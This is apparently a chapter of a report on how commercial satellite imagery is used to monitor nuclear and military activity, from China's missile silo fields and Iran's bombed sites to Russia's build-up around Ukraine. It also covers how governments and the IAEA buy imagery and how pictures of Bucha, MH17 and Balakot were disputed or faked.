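Further evidence came from images taken before the shelters went up, which showed circular pits at some of the Yumen sites. Trenches, presumably for communications cables, connected groups of ten sites to what looked like underground control centres. Still, in the summer of 2021 nobody outside government had seen a finished silo at any of the three fields, and some Chinese commentators offered another explanation.

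The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, reported that some people in China thought the supposed silos might be wind turbine foundations, according to Arise News' *China building second nuclear missiles base, analysts say*. In *China Ballistic Missiles and Nuclear Arms Thread*, a forum user, Godzilla, argued that Yumen is in an area with large wind projects, where turbines have rotors about 165 metres across. A rule of thumb is to space turbines 15 rotor widths apart, which would be about 2.5 km, close to the spacing in the pictures. Pearls and Irritations' *The mirage of China's offensive nuclear strategy* later added that a foundation can easily wait a year or two for its turbine, so the absence of towers proved little. According to the South China Morning Post's *Is China building a vast network of nuclear missile silos?*, Zhou Chenming, a military commentator in Beijing, thought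 the sites were too close together to be silos.

The spacing could fit either missile silos or wind turbines, but the shelters were much harder to explain as part of a wind farm. Most were inflated domes with separate airlocks for people and vehicles, and identical domes stood over the suspected silos at Jilantai. The Federation of American Scientists examined another Chinese site with a similar pattern of spacing but much shorter gaps, and sharper images showed small, very different structures for turbines. Its analysts found no other group of inflated domes on this scale in China. They accepted that China might put turbines among the silos, as the United States has done.

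By late 2021 China had removed at least 29 of the shelters at Yumen. Underneath were what looked like silo hatches on raised mounds, with access roads that curved widely enough for long vehicles. These findings made the wind-farm explanation very weak, but the FAS analysts kept calling the silos "suspected" or "apparent", partly to guard against seeing what they expected to see.

### Are there missiles in them?

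Satellite images cannot show whether a closed silo holds a missile. Lewis leaned towards the view that China was building many more silos than missiles, so that an attacker would have to waste warheads on empty ones. The United States had planned such a "shell game" in the late 1970s, with 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles. The layout at Yumen was closer to that plan than to older Chinese bases, and this similarity also offered an answer to Zhou's objection about crowding. Eveleth was neutral. Kristensen and Korda doubted the theory after the other fields were discovered, because one large field should have been enough for a shell game.

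The Pentagon's 2024 annual report on China's military mentioned "at least some" missiles in the new silos. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon judged that China had "likely loaded" more than 100 of the silos with DF-31-class missiles, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). Lewis and Eveleth had expected the newer DF-41. They had identified the construction correctly, but they could not tell from the pictures what would go into the silos.

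Commercial images still cannot confirm the Pentagon's figure for missiles in China's silos. Korda (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that his team regularly monitors all three silo fields and has not found enough evidence to support the figure. He thinks the Pentagon may be relying mainly on human sources or intercepted communications. If the figure is right, roughly a third of the silos had missiles. China could be hiding its missiles among empty silos, or it could have been partway through loading them. Anyone outside government who uses the figure is relying on the Pentagon's word, much as the public did with Soviet missiles before 1995.

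Analysts can keep monitoring activity above ground. Torode, Chen and Kawoosa (2026), in *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, reported that satellite images showed a wide network of new military sites around China's missile silo fields. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, found that China was still developing all three fields.

The United States government almost certainly knew about the silos before Eveleth did. The rumour came from Washington, and the Pentagon had reported since 2018 that China appeared to be considering silos for the DF-41. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* is right in the sense that the public first learned the silos' locations and numbers from commercial imagery. According to The Washington Times (2025), the Pentagon did not publish the location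 and layout of the three fields until December 2025, more than four years after the researchers did.

The disclosures also suited the American military because, Müller argues, they supported what it had been claiming without it having to release its own pictures. Admiral Charles Richard, the commander of American nuclear forces, encouraged open-source analysts to "keep looking", and in March 2022 he cited the commercial images to Congress. The analysts at Middlebury and FAS mostly favoured arms control and had little say in how he used their work.

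China took much longer to acknowledge the silos. In January 2022 a senior Foreign Ministry official would not confirm that they existed and said that satellite images were a poor basis for estimating China's arsenal. His caution about the estimate was reasonable, since 320 silos need not hold 320 missiles. China first publicly acknowledged the silos in September 2026, according to *FOTO Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026), a report in the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list.

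### Yongbyon and the value of routine monitoring

Analysts can monitor a site for decades after finding it. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors from Yongbyon in April 2009, and outsiders have since followed the site mainly by satellite. People who have looked at hundreds of pictures of the same place know what is normal there, so they can notice when vehicles have moved, snow has melted on one roof but not on its neighbour, or water is flowing from a pipe that was dry last month.

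Analysts can also use a long series of pictures to estimate roughly how much a site produces. Yongbyon's small reactor makes plutonium for weapons, up to about 6 kg a year at full power, and it discharges warm cooling water into the river beside it when it runs. If analysts have pictures spread evenly over a year and see the discharge in half of them, the reactor probably ran for about half the year and made at most about 3 kg. A single picture would show only whether it was running that day. The estimate is an upper limit because analysts cannot tell the reactor's exact power from the discharge. An operator who knew the satellite schedule could also bias the sample. Uranium enrichment is harder to estimate, because working cooling units suggest that a plant is operating but not how highly it is enriching the uranium.

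Gaps between satellite pictures can matter politically. In 2018 North Korea began dismantling a rocket site at Tongchang-ri, on its west coast. Pictures taken two days after Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Hanoi in February 2019 showed cranes and a new roof under construction, according to KUNR's *New Satellite Images Show Activity At North Korean Missile Testing Site* (2019). It was unclear whether the rebuilding had started before or after the summit, which ended without a deal. If it started before, Kim may have been preparing for failure or putting pressure on Trump, whereas a later start looks more like a reaction. A clear picture from the last day of the summit could have helped to separate these explanations, though it could not have shown what Kim was thinking.

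Computers can now do some of the routine work. Two Stanford students, Shala and Leede, used software from the company Orbital Insight to count vehicles in 84 pictures of Natanz taken between May 2018 and May 2021, about one every 13 days. They compared the car park outside the main site with a construction area to the south. They concluded with high confidence that Iran was building an underground plant to assemble advanced centrifuges, according to CISAC's *A class project shines new light on an Iranian nuclear facility*. The counts helped to show when and where people were working but could not show what Iran planned to assemble, so the students' confidence on that point must have depended on other evidence.

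American agencies also photograph these sites, so they probably learn little from outside monitoring. It is more useful to journalists and to governments without good satellites, who can check an official claim against years of earlier pictures. In *Commercial Satellite Imagery Analysis for Countering Nuclear Proliferation*, Albright, Burkhard and Lach believe that such work has also changed government policy. They work in the field, and it is hard to separate the effect of their pictures from the effect of secret intelligence that officials already had.

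### Iran's nuclear sites since June 2025

Fordow, Iran's second enrichment plant, shows what outside analysts can miss. Iran built it inside a mountain near Qom, and the American, British and French governments revealed it in September 2009. Analysts at Albright's institute then went back through archived satellite images. Brannan's *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* dates the start of construction to between January 2006 and June 2007. Pictures of the work had existed for at least two years before the announcement, but nobody outside government had publicly recognised what they showed. Tunnel entrances were visible even in 2004, though they probably had nothing to do with enrichment at that time.

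In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Commercial satellite images soon showed holes in the ridge above Fordow and wrecked buildings at Natanz and Isfahan, where Iran converted uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. Within days Albright judged that the strikes had largely destroyed both the underground halls and the pilot plant at Natanz, and that Iran could no longer make uranium gas or uranium metal at Isfahan. Analysts can see damage to buildings above ground fairly easily, but they have to infer the condition of centrifuges under metres of earth and concrete from where the bombs hit, what kind they were, and how easily centrifuges break.

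The most important uncertainty was about Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. Albright estimated that before the strikes Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for nine bombs within a month. A few trucks could carry the stock. When his interviewer mentioned satellite pictures of trucks at an enrichment site shortly before the bombing, Albright said nobody knew what they had taken away. He assumed Iran had already moved the material from Isfahan and Fordow. A couple of years earlier most of it had been in one building at Isfahan, but he knew that from the IAEA, whose inspectors had been able to go inside.

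Iran then kept the inspectors out of the bombed sites, but analysts could still watch for digging, repairs and vehicles. They paid particular attention to Pickaxe Mountain, a large underground facility about a mile south of Natanz. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, studied its tunnel entrances. A bank of earth in front of the southern entrance suggested that nobody was using it. CSIS analysts found the construction highly suspicious but could not tell the facility's overall purpose from the images, according to the center's *Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity in Iran*.

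Asked about Pickaxe Mountain on 26 September 2025, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that satellite pictures were not enough and that the IAEA's inspectors should verify the site on the ground. He was right about the pictures, but as CSIS pointed out, his own government was keeping out the inspectors who could have verified it. Governments with spies or intercepted messages may know more about the site than outside analysts do.

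Before the new strikes of 2026, Vantor's satellites recorded workers clearing debris and making repairs at Iran's pilot enrichment plant at Natanz, which the 2025 bombing had badly damaged. Vantor's *When Events Can Be Seen from Space* (2026) presents the sequence alongside a new picture of the complex from 7 March 2026. The company was advertising its products, but anyone with access to another firm's pictures could check the basic claim. An obvious explanation is that Iran hoped to enrich uranium there again, but it could also have been making the building safe, recovering equipment to use elsewhere, or hiding the damage from satellites. An inspector inside the building could have determined the purpose fairly quickly.

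## How governments and inspectors use and pay for private imagery

The United States government buys many commercial satellite pictures, even though its own agencies almost certainly knew about Natanz and the Chinese silo fields before any outside analyst did. Borowitz gives two reasons. Extra satellites let the government see more places more often, in some cases quickly enough to guide decisions in battle. Commercial pictures are also much easier to share, because officials must get a spy satellite's picture declassified before passing it on, and even then it may reveal what the satellite can do.

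### Pictures that officials can show

In August 2019, Donald Trump posted a photograph from an intelligence briefing that showed an Iranian launch pad after a rocket had exploded on it. Amateur satellite trackers soon used the shadows and camera angle to identify the American satellite that took it, and anyone could see that it was much sharper than commercial pictures. A commercial picture of the same pad would have revealed nothing new about the camera, since companies advertise their pixel sizes.

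Secrecy is a particular problem in court, where the defence must be able to challenge the evidence. In the Dutch trial over the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, the United States supplied a written statement about the missile launch but would not release the satellite images behind it. With commercial imagery, a defendant who doubts a picture or an ally who suspects Washington of exaggerating can buy the same file from the archive, or look for another company's picture of the same place.

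Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) also lists ways governments can use commercial pictures beyond these: publishing them to try to deter an adversary, passing them to a partner already fighting, or using them to influence public opinion. Officials who want to influence opinion will naturally point to the pictures that help their case, so a genuine picture can still give a one-sided impression.

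### Russia's build-up around Ukraine

The United States tried all of these uses before and after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in spring 2021, alongside a military exercise. CSIS's *Moscow's Continuing Ukrainian Buildup* points out that there was no exercise to explain the build-up that autumn.

On 1 November 2021, Maxar photographed a new Russian military build-up near Yelnya, a Russian town about 250 km from the Ukrainian border. *Satellite Images Show New Russian Military Buildup Near Ukraine* (Woodruff Swan and McLeary, 2021) reported that tanks, self-propelled artillery and ground troops were gathering there. Some belonged to the elite 1st Guards Tank Army, and the units had begun leaving their usual bases in late September. By 9 November, hundreds of tanks and other vehicles from the 41st Combined Arms Army stood in a training area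 nearby, according to the Maxar captions in Military Times' *Russian military buildup* (2021). That army is based in Siberia, more than 3,000 km away, so a routine local exercise was an unlikely explanation.

Maxar also photographed several battle groups at the Opuk training area in Crimea on 26 November and 22 December. Analysts used videos posted online to follow units between satellite passes. DFRLab's *How Russia is placing troops and equipment near the Ukraine border* (2021) includes TikTok clips of air-defence missile launchers and howitzers on their way to Kerch, in Crimea. The analysts could tell which brigade the weapons came from, which satellite pictures rarely show.

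Satellite images from late January 2022 showed fairly conclusively that soldiers had moved in at Yelnya. The Economist's *Ukraine and Russia*, which drew on Planet and Maxar images and on the defence analysis firm Janes, describes melted snow on heated tents and ground turned to slush by heavy foot traffic. The soldiers' presence mattered because parked tanks alone do not prove that an army is ready to fight, since the crews may still be at home.

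The signs became more alarming in February 2022, when Maxar reported large new deployments in Crimea, Belarus and Russia's Kursk region. Pictures also appeared to show field hospitals at two places in Belarus, according to The Moscow Times' *New Satellite Images Indicate Ongoing Russian Military Buildup on Ukraine Border* (2022). On 14 February, ten days before Russia invaded Ukraine, the company said that attack helicopters and ground-attack aircraft had arrived at forward positions and that some ground units had left their garrisons, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Continued to Mass Troops Near Ukraine Over the Weekend* (2022).

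Before the war, American officials encouraged satellite companies to publish pictures of Russian activity, according to Borowitz, and they bought images and analysis that they could share with others. The public got such a good view of the Russian army partly because the American government wanted it to, though the encouragement did not make the pictures less accurate.

Moscow gave two answers that were hard to reconcile. On 2 November the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, dismissed the reports about Yelnya as "cheap, fake news", according to The Washington Times (2021). He also said that troop movements inside Russia were purely an internal matter, according to Ukrinform's *Kremlin says reports on movement of forces near Ukraine border*. On 24 December the Kremlin repeated that it could move its forces on Russian territory as it saw fit, according to Reuters (2021), which said it could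 not independently verify Maxar's latest images. The second answer was much easier to defend than a denial, because it conceded that the tanks were there and left only Russia's intentions in dispute.

Several friendly governments also doubted that Russia would invade. The Guardian interviewed more than 100 officials and other insiders about the American and British warnings and why other countries' intelligence services did not believe them (reprinted in the Taipei Times, 2026). A senior Ukrainian official recalled that the French and Germans had told President Volodymyr Zelensky the warnings were nonsense, according to Hvylya's *Don't Listen, It's Nonsense*. Emmanuel Macron and Olaf Scholz both travelled to Moscow in February 2022 believing they could talk Vladimir Putin out of an attack. After the invasion, Thierry Burkhard, France's chief of defence staff, said French intelligence services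 had thought that conquering Ukraine would be monstrously costly and that Russia had other options.

Burkhard's explanation concerned what Putin would decide and had little to do with how many tanks he had. Suppose a government in January 2022 put the chance of a full invasion at 20% and the chance that Putin was only applying pressure at 80%. Pressure works best when the other side can see the tanks, so he would probably have massed them either way. If pictures of massed tanks were 95% likely before an invasion and 80% likely if he was only applying pressure, seeing them should have raised the estimated chance of invasion only to about 23%.

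Field hospitals would be stronger evidence of a coming invasion, because they are less necessary for a bluff. If they were 90% likely before an invasion and 50% likely during a bluff, the estimate would rise to about 35%. A government could therefore reason sensibly from the pictures and still think war unlikely. American and British agencies were more confident that Russia would invade because they had detailed secret information about the Kremlin's plans. They could describe this information to their allies but could not publish much of it, and the false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war made their descriptions easier to doubt.

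Publishing satellite images of Russia's military buildup did not stop Putin from invading Ukraine in 2022. Exposure deters governments that need surprise or fear the reaction, but Russia had massed its army in plain view while pressing the United States for talks on security guarantees. The publicity may have helped Western governments agree quickly to support Ukraine, though the invasion itself probably persuaded them more than the images did.

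Ukraine used commercial satellite imagery more directly once the fighting started. In early March 2022 its vice prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked eight companies for data. Within the first two weeks of the war, the government had received images covering more than 40 million square kilometres, over 60 times the area of Ukraine, so the satellites must have photographed much of the war zone repeatedly. By the end of April, pictures from American companies were arriving within minutes of collection. The US government bought many of them on Ukraine's behalf, which also let it suspend Ukraine's access, as it did for a time in 2025. Other pictures became evidence of possible war crimes, most famously those of bodies in the streets of Bucha.

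### What nuclear inspectors can conclude

The IAEA has no satellites, and it once depended on the pictures governments chose to show it. Its Statute asks members to supply information that they judge would be helpful. In February 1993 American officials showed the agency's board secret satellite photographs suggesting that North Korea had hidden nuclear waste at Yongbyon. The board asked North Korea to let inspectors into two sites. North Korea refused, complaining that the agency was relying on intelligence from a hostile country, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

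Commercial satellite images give the International Atomic Energy Agency more independence because it can choose the place and date itself. In the early 2000s, its Department of Safeguards, which carries out inspections, set up a unit to analyse satellite imagery.

No treaty gives the IAEA a specific right to buy satellite pictures, but it doesn't need one because they are sold commercially. Its authority to act on them comes from its safeguards agreements with individual states, under which it verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the agency put much more effort into finding material and sites that states had not declared. Satellite pictures suit that work because they can reveal buildings that inspectors would not otherwise know to visit.

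Analysts at the International Atomic Energy Agency can check satellite images against what states declare under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the agency introduced in 1997 and most states have since adopted. The protocol requires a state to describe each building on its nuclear sites and provide a map. If a recent image shows a building that is missing from the map, the agency can ask about it and send inspectors, usually at 24 hours' notice. The agency must give the state a chance to explain the discrepancy before drawing any conclusion, since the building could be something as ordinary as a canteen.

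Nuclear inspectors try to keep their inquiries confidential, but buying images can reveal what they are investigating. If they order a new image of an unremarkable warehouse, the imagery company learns that the site may interest them, and the company's government might learn this too. Buying from several suppliers spreads this risk but does not remove it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency can conclude little when it has to rely mainly on satellite images, as it does in North Korea. Since its inspectors left the country, the agency has reported signs that reactors and enrichment plants at Yongbyon were operating, but it says it cannot confirm what is happening there without access. It has faced a similar problem at Iran's bombed sites since June 2025.

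The agency got further in Syria because it had evidence besides satellite images. Israel bombed the Al Kibar site in September 2007, and inspectors reached it in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. They found uranium particles that did not match anything Syria had declared. The agency combined the samples with satellite images, information from other governments and records of Syria's purchases. In May 2011 it concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor.

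Satellite images are almost no help with the International Atomic Energy Agency's most basic job, accounting for nuclear material by weight. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and as metal that much uranium would take up only a little over a litre.

### Who pays for the satellites

The IAEA and the newspapers are small customers compared with defence ministries and intelligence agencies. In the United States, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) buys commercial imagery in bulk for the rest of the government through its Electro-Optical Commercial Layer programme. In May 2022 it awarded ten-year contracts under the programme to Maxar, Planet and BlackSky. Maxar's was worth up to $3.24 billion and BlackSky's up to $1.02 billion, if the government exercised every option. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses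 imagery for the American military and intelligence services, mostly buys monitoring and analysis.

The table shows how much two of these companies earn from governments. The figures come from a quarterly filing by Planet Labs (2026) and from BlackSky's annual filing for 2025, and they include some revenue from work other than selling pictures, such as building satellites.

| Company | Period | Governments | Commercial and other |
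|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | February to April 2026 | $77.6 million (82%), of which defence and intelligence $61.4 million | $16.6 million (18%) |
| BlackSky | 2025 | $103.8 million (97%), of which the US government $45.8 million | $2.8 million (3%) |

Vantor has been privately owned since 2023 and does not publish a comparable breakdown. It is a key supplier to American intelligence agencies, which suggests that governments are major customers for it too.

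Planet has come to depend more on defence customers, whose share of its revenue rose from 55% in February to April 2025 to 65% in the same months of 2026. In the next quarter, from May to July 2026, total revenue rose 58% from a year earlier to $116 million, while defence and intelligence revenue rose by more than 90%, according to Planet Labs' *Q2 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Its other business grew much more slowly, which implies a defence share of about 70%, though a satellite delivered to Sweden's armed forces inflated that share.

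BlackSky has become less dependent on the American government. Its agencies accounted for 60% of the company's revenue in 2024 and 43% in 2025. Their payments fell by about a quarter in 2025, while foreign governments' payments rose by about half. Three foreign countries together supplied 46% of that year's revenue. The company expects this foreign business to last. Most of the $240 million in contracts it reported in its *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) were multi-year international ones.

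American spending is less predictable. The NRO's programme recently faced possible cuts, which the heads of BlackSky and other imaging companies publicly opposed. Congress then approved the money, according to Via Satellite's *BlackSky's Growth Contracts in 2025 for Second Year* (2026), but BlackSky still had to wait to learn how the government would spend it.

The NGA buys analysis as well as images. In August 2026 it awarded Planet $8 million for a service that uses AI to search the company's archive for patterns that might give early warning of a threat. The archive holds thousands of images of every point on land. Planet said that the agency had considered no other supplier. The project grew out of a trial supporting the American command for the Indo-Pacific, whose region includes China.

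### Capacity reserved for one state

Some governments sign "dedicated capacity" contracts, which reserve some of a company's satellite time for their own orders so that they do not have to queue with other customers. The company keeps ownership of the satellites.

In September 2026, Planet announced that Germany had become the first civil government to buy the service (Planet Labs, *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract*, 2026). The Interior Ministry gets exclusive use of the reserved capacity, and Germany's mapping agency will coordinate orders and distribute the pictures to other civil authorities. Planet will supply the data through computers in Europe. The contract is worth at most €25 million over five years, including options (Planet Labs, *Planet Reports Financial Results for Second Quarter of Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026), a modest sum for a company that expects to earn at least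 $430 million this fiscal year.

A state can also buy the satellite outright. Planet launched one for the Swedish armed forces in May 2026, four months after signing the contract, and handed it over once it was working. The company says it has identified more than $4 billion in potential satellite services business, though these prospects may not become contracts. Its new Berlin factory should eventually be able to build up to 60 satellites a year. Planet Labs' *Planet Opens State-of-the-Art Satellite Manufacturing in Berlin* (2026) presents the factory as a way for Germany and Europe to gain "sovereign" capacity.

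The contract determines how sovereign a state's imaging capacity is. A state that owns and controls its satellite can keep using it even if the supplier later objects, while one that rents time on Planet's satellites still relies on an American parent company, which acknowledges in its filings that it needs continued approval from American regulators to operate.

A satellite can point at only one target at a time. If three governments have reserved the few minutes when it is over the Persian Gulf, a newspaper's order for the same minutes will have to wait. Other customers can still photograph the places those governments chose, with other satellites or on another pass. The wait matters most in a crisis, when governments and newspapers are all likely to want pictures of the same places.

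### What the payers get

One argument for government spending on private imagery is that nobody else would pay for the satellites. At the rate of early 2026, Planet's commercial customers would bring in about $66 million a year. The company expects to spend $100 million to $115 million this fiscal year on satellites, factories and other capital investment, a figure that excludes most staff pay. BlackSky's commercial sales are very small. Vantor can afford to give images to news organisations for free because other customers pay. Without government contracts, the archives would hold far fewer images of Yongbyon or Yumen, and researchers outside government could probably not have afforded to commission them.

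The less favourable view is that a company will hesitate to upset a customer it cannot replace. *Nowhere to hide* describes many American imaging companies as "beholden" to the intelligence agencies through their NRO and NGA contracts. An agency can put pressure on a company without threatening it, because an executive who is quietly asked to delay some pictures knows that the contract will come up for renewal.

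Customers probably get less of this leverage from being able to cancel contracts than from deciding whether to renew them, at least at Planet. In July 2026 the company had about $815 million of expected revenue from contracts and orders. Only about $62 million of that came from contracts that customers could end without a substantial penalty, or from orders for which governments had not yet appropriated money. But contracts expire, and about half of the total was due within a year. The US government also licenses the satellites, which gives it influence over American companies even when it is not their largest customer.

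Foreign contracts reduce the American government's financial leverage over imagery firms. If American agencies stopped buying from BlackSky, the company would lose much of its revenue but keep more than half. However, it now has to satisfy several governments, any of which might prefer that images of its own bases, or those of its friends, not appear in the press.

Governments that buy imagery have leverage over the companies that sell it, but that leverage matters only when the government wants something hidden. In 2022 the American government wanted the world to see the Russian army, so the companies could satisfy their largest customer and inform the public with the same images. That April David Gauthier, then head of commercial operations at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), warned reporters that in a Middle East crisis the companies' obligations to their customers might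 conflict with the American military's wishes. In 2026, during the war with Iran, American officials quietly urged companies to withhold images.

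## How images are disputed, misread and faked

A government embarrassed by a satellite picture can say that the date or location is wrong, that the picture is fake, or that it shows something innocent. Chinese commentators, for example, suggested that the Yumen silos might be wind turbines. Analysts can usually settle disputes about date and location, but disputes about what a picture means are harder to settle because they often depend on facts that satellites can't record.

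### The bodies at Bucha

Russian troops occupied Bucha, a town near Kyiv, until about 30 March 2022. Videos from early April showed bodies lying along Yablunska Street. Russia's envoy to the United Nations, Vasily Nebenzya, said the bodies had not been there before the troops left, according to ABS-CBN's *Satellite images show bodies in Bucha for weeks, rebutting Moscow claim*. Former president Dmitry Medvedev said instead that Western public relations companies had fabricated the photographs, according to Michigan Public's *In Bucha, death, devastation and a graveyard of mines* (2022). The two claims are hard to reconcile, because anyone who had placed real bodies in the street would not have needed to fabricate photographs.

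Nebenzya's version could be checked against dated images. Maxar gave Reuters nine images from 18, 19 and 31 March, and at least four appeared to show bodies on the street, according to Cyprus Mail's *Satellite images indicate that Bucha civilian atrocities were not staged* (2022). The New York Times compared the 19 March image with a video of 2 April and found the bodies in the same positions. It traced some of them back to 11 March, DW reported. The news agency AFP, whose team had seen at least 22 dead people in civilian clothes, also matched several of them to Maxar's image, according to The Moscow Times (2022).

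Moscow's supporters then disputed the date of Maxar's image. WarOnFakes, a website that Russian embassies promoted, said the company's archive contained nothing from 19 March. Strick (*Disinformation & Denial*, 2022) found that the site had searched with a filter that hid images taken too far from the vertical. The image appeared once he changed the filter, and the reseller Apollo Mapping also listed it.

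Rybar, a Telegram channel, objected that the shadows did not fit nine in the morning. It was right about the shadows but had forgotten the time zone. The catalogue time of 09:08 was in Coordinated Universal Time, which was 11:08 in Bucha. Strick measured the shadows and found that the sun had been at 161 degrees, clockwise from north, exactly where it should have been at 11:08. At 09:08 local time it would have been at about 128 degrees.

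The direction of the shadows supports the time but does not confirm the date, although Strick takes it as confirming both. The standard formulas put the sun within a degree of the same direction at the same hour on 19 March and 2 April, so the direction of the shadows could not rule out a picture taken after the Russians left. Their length could have helped, since a 10-metre pole would have cast a shadow of about 13 metres on 19 March and a little under 11 metres on 2 April.

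A Planet image from 21 March, which Strick's organisation obtained separately, is the better evidence for the date. It shows marks in the same places as the bodies in Maxar's image. Nebenzya could be right only if both companies had misdated their images in the same way. His account of when the bodies appeared is therefore untenable, although the images could not show who had killed these people.

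On 7 April Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, told Sky News that Maxar had a close relationship with the Pentagon and did not date its images. Maxar did date its images, but the claim about the Pentagon was reasonable as a description of its business, and Planet sells to American agencies too. Russia has its own imaging satellites, and the obvious rebuttal would have been a picture of an empty street in mid-March, but none of the replies that Strick collected included one.

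### Russia's pictures after the downing of MH17

Eight years earlier Russia had published satellite pictures of its own. On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. Four days later the Russian defence ministry showed journalists images that supposedly proved Ukrainian Buk missile launchers had been in position to shoot down the plane. According to the ministry, the images showed a Buk at a Ukrainian base near Donetsk on 14 July that was missing on 17 July, and two Buks in a field near the village of Zaroshchenske on the day of the crash.

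The investigative group Bellingcat used donations to buy a DigitalGlobe picture of the base, taken on 17 July within 36 minutes of the time on Russia's. Bellingcat's *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* (2015) lists five mismatches. In the purchased picture the Buk had not moved, other vehicles were parked differently, and vegetation visible in the Russian pictures was gone. Google Earth images showed that the vegetation had been cleared by 2 July. The Russian pictures also showed a gap in the vegetation that had not yet appeared on 30 May, so they were taken between those dates. When challenged, the ministry insisted that its times and locations were "absolutely accurate", which counts against accidental mislabelling.

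The Dutch-led criminal investigation checked the pictures against its own material and agreed. According to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Alternative scenarios* (2020), the Buk at the base was a broken one the Ukrainians had abandoned. It sat in the same spot, with its upper part turned to the same angle, in images from 30 May to 3 September. At Zaroshchenske, Google Earth showed a field ploughed or otherwise disturbed on 16 July, but the field was untouched in Russia's picture dated 17 July. Russia's picture dated 18 July was clear, although the Dutch meteorological institute found heavy cloud over the area that day.

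Investigators began asking Russia for the original files in October 2015. A week before the trial opened in March 2020, Russia replied that it had not kept the Zaroshchenske images because cloud covered up to 90% or more of them, and that it discarded any image with more than 60% cloud. A mostly cloudy image can have a gap over the relevant field, though two such gaps in two days would be unlikely. It is also hard to see why a ministry would discard images that it thought showed who had killed 298 people.

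Dill, Lewis and colleagues (2016) tried to detect the editing directly with Tungstène, a program that maps differences in compression and noise across an image. A pasted-in object often has different noise from its surroundings. The researchers concluded that someone had almost certainly altered or added a cloud over the base. In the program's output, the two launchers in the field looked more like the slide's labels than the ground beneath them.

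This evidence was weaker than Bellingcat's. Russia had released only small, labelled copies of slides, and it said it had blurred the field to hide how good its satellite was. Those steps also change the noise. *‘Fraud’ Alleged in NYT’s MH-17 Report* (2016), a Consortium News article hostile to the accusation against Russia, reported that one imaging expert called the analysis "amateur hour" if it was not a deliberate deception. Dill and colleagues acknowledged that the copies were poor and asked for the originals. Bellingcat's comparison of vegetation, by contrast, needed no special software, and anyone who doubted it could buy the same picture.

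Marco Langbroek, who writes the satellite-tracking blog SatTrackCam (2016), tested the imagery another way, by working out where the satellite must have been in its orbit. In a passage quoted beneath the article by Dill and colleagues, he found that it could have seen the field only at a slant, 45 to 57.5 degrees above the horizontal, and that the Buks did not appear to have been photographed from such an angle.

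In November 2022 the District Court of The Hague found that a Buk missile fired from a field near Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory, had destroyed flight MH17. According to the court's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the judges said that material from the Russian authorities had repeatedly turned out to be forged or to show signs of tampering. The judges also used satellite pictures, which showed that a dark patch and tracks more than three metres wide had appeared in the field between 16 and 20 July 2014. They considered these alongside intercepted calls, phone-mast records, videos, an eyewitness account and pieces of the missile, and thought it inconceivable that anyone could have faked so many kinds of evidence so quickly and consistently.

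Sputnik (2022) reported Moscow's complaint that Washington had refused to release its satellite images. That was a fair criticism of the American evidence, though US officials had let a Dutch prosecutor compare their written statement with secret sources. He reported that the sources supported it, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of satellite data*. Babel's *ECHR recognized that Russia shot down the Malaysian Boeing* reports that the European Court of Human Rights later also held Russia responsible for the downing and found that it had spread disinformation to blame Ukraine.

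A government can also misdescribe a correctly dated picture. In 2016 Russia used satellite images to argue that damage to the Al-Quds hospital in Syria was already there in October 2015. DFRLab's *Lie in the Sky* (2016) pointed out that Russia's own picture from April 2016 showed new damage. Commercial images narrowed the date of that damage to between 25 and 29 April.

### Did India hit the camp at Balakot?

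On 26 February 2019 Indian aircraft bombed what India called a training camp of the militant group Jaish-e-Mohammad, near Balakot in Pakistan. India said it had killed "a very large number" of militants. A Planet image from 4 March, with details as small as 72 centimetres, showed at least six buildings standing at the site, according to The Japan Times' *Satellite images show madrassa buildings still standing* (2019). Scarr's *Satellite images show madrasa still standing at Balakot* reported no visible holes in the roofs, scorch marks or blown-out walls.

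According to The Quint's *Satellite Images vs Bunker Buster Ammo*, Indian media replied that the bombs had penetrating warheads, which go through a roof and do their damage inside. This was a reasonable objection to Planet's picture, because a 2,000-pound bomb is only about half a metre wide and its entry hole might have filled a single pixel.

A sharper image from European Space Imaging, Maxar's distributor, made the objection much weaker. Analysts writing for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) found the roofs "conspicuously undamaged" and inconsistent with the reported weapon, according to NewsClick's *Balakot Air Strike Missed Its Intended Targets, Suggests New Satellite Imagery*. Jane's, the defence publisher, also concluded that no weapon had struck the buildings. It noted that most people at the camp would have been asleep indoors, so killing many of them should have left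 visible damage. But Jane's agreed with India that the site had been in use, because images from August 2018 showed about 40 people lined up there, according to The Citizen's *Jane’s Defence Weekly Says Targets Not Hit by Indian Military*.

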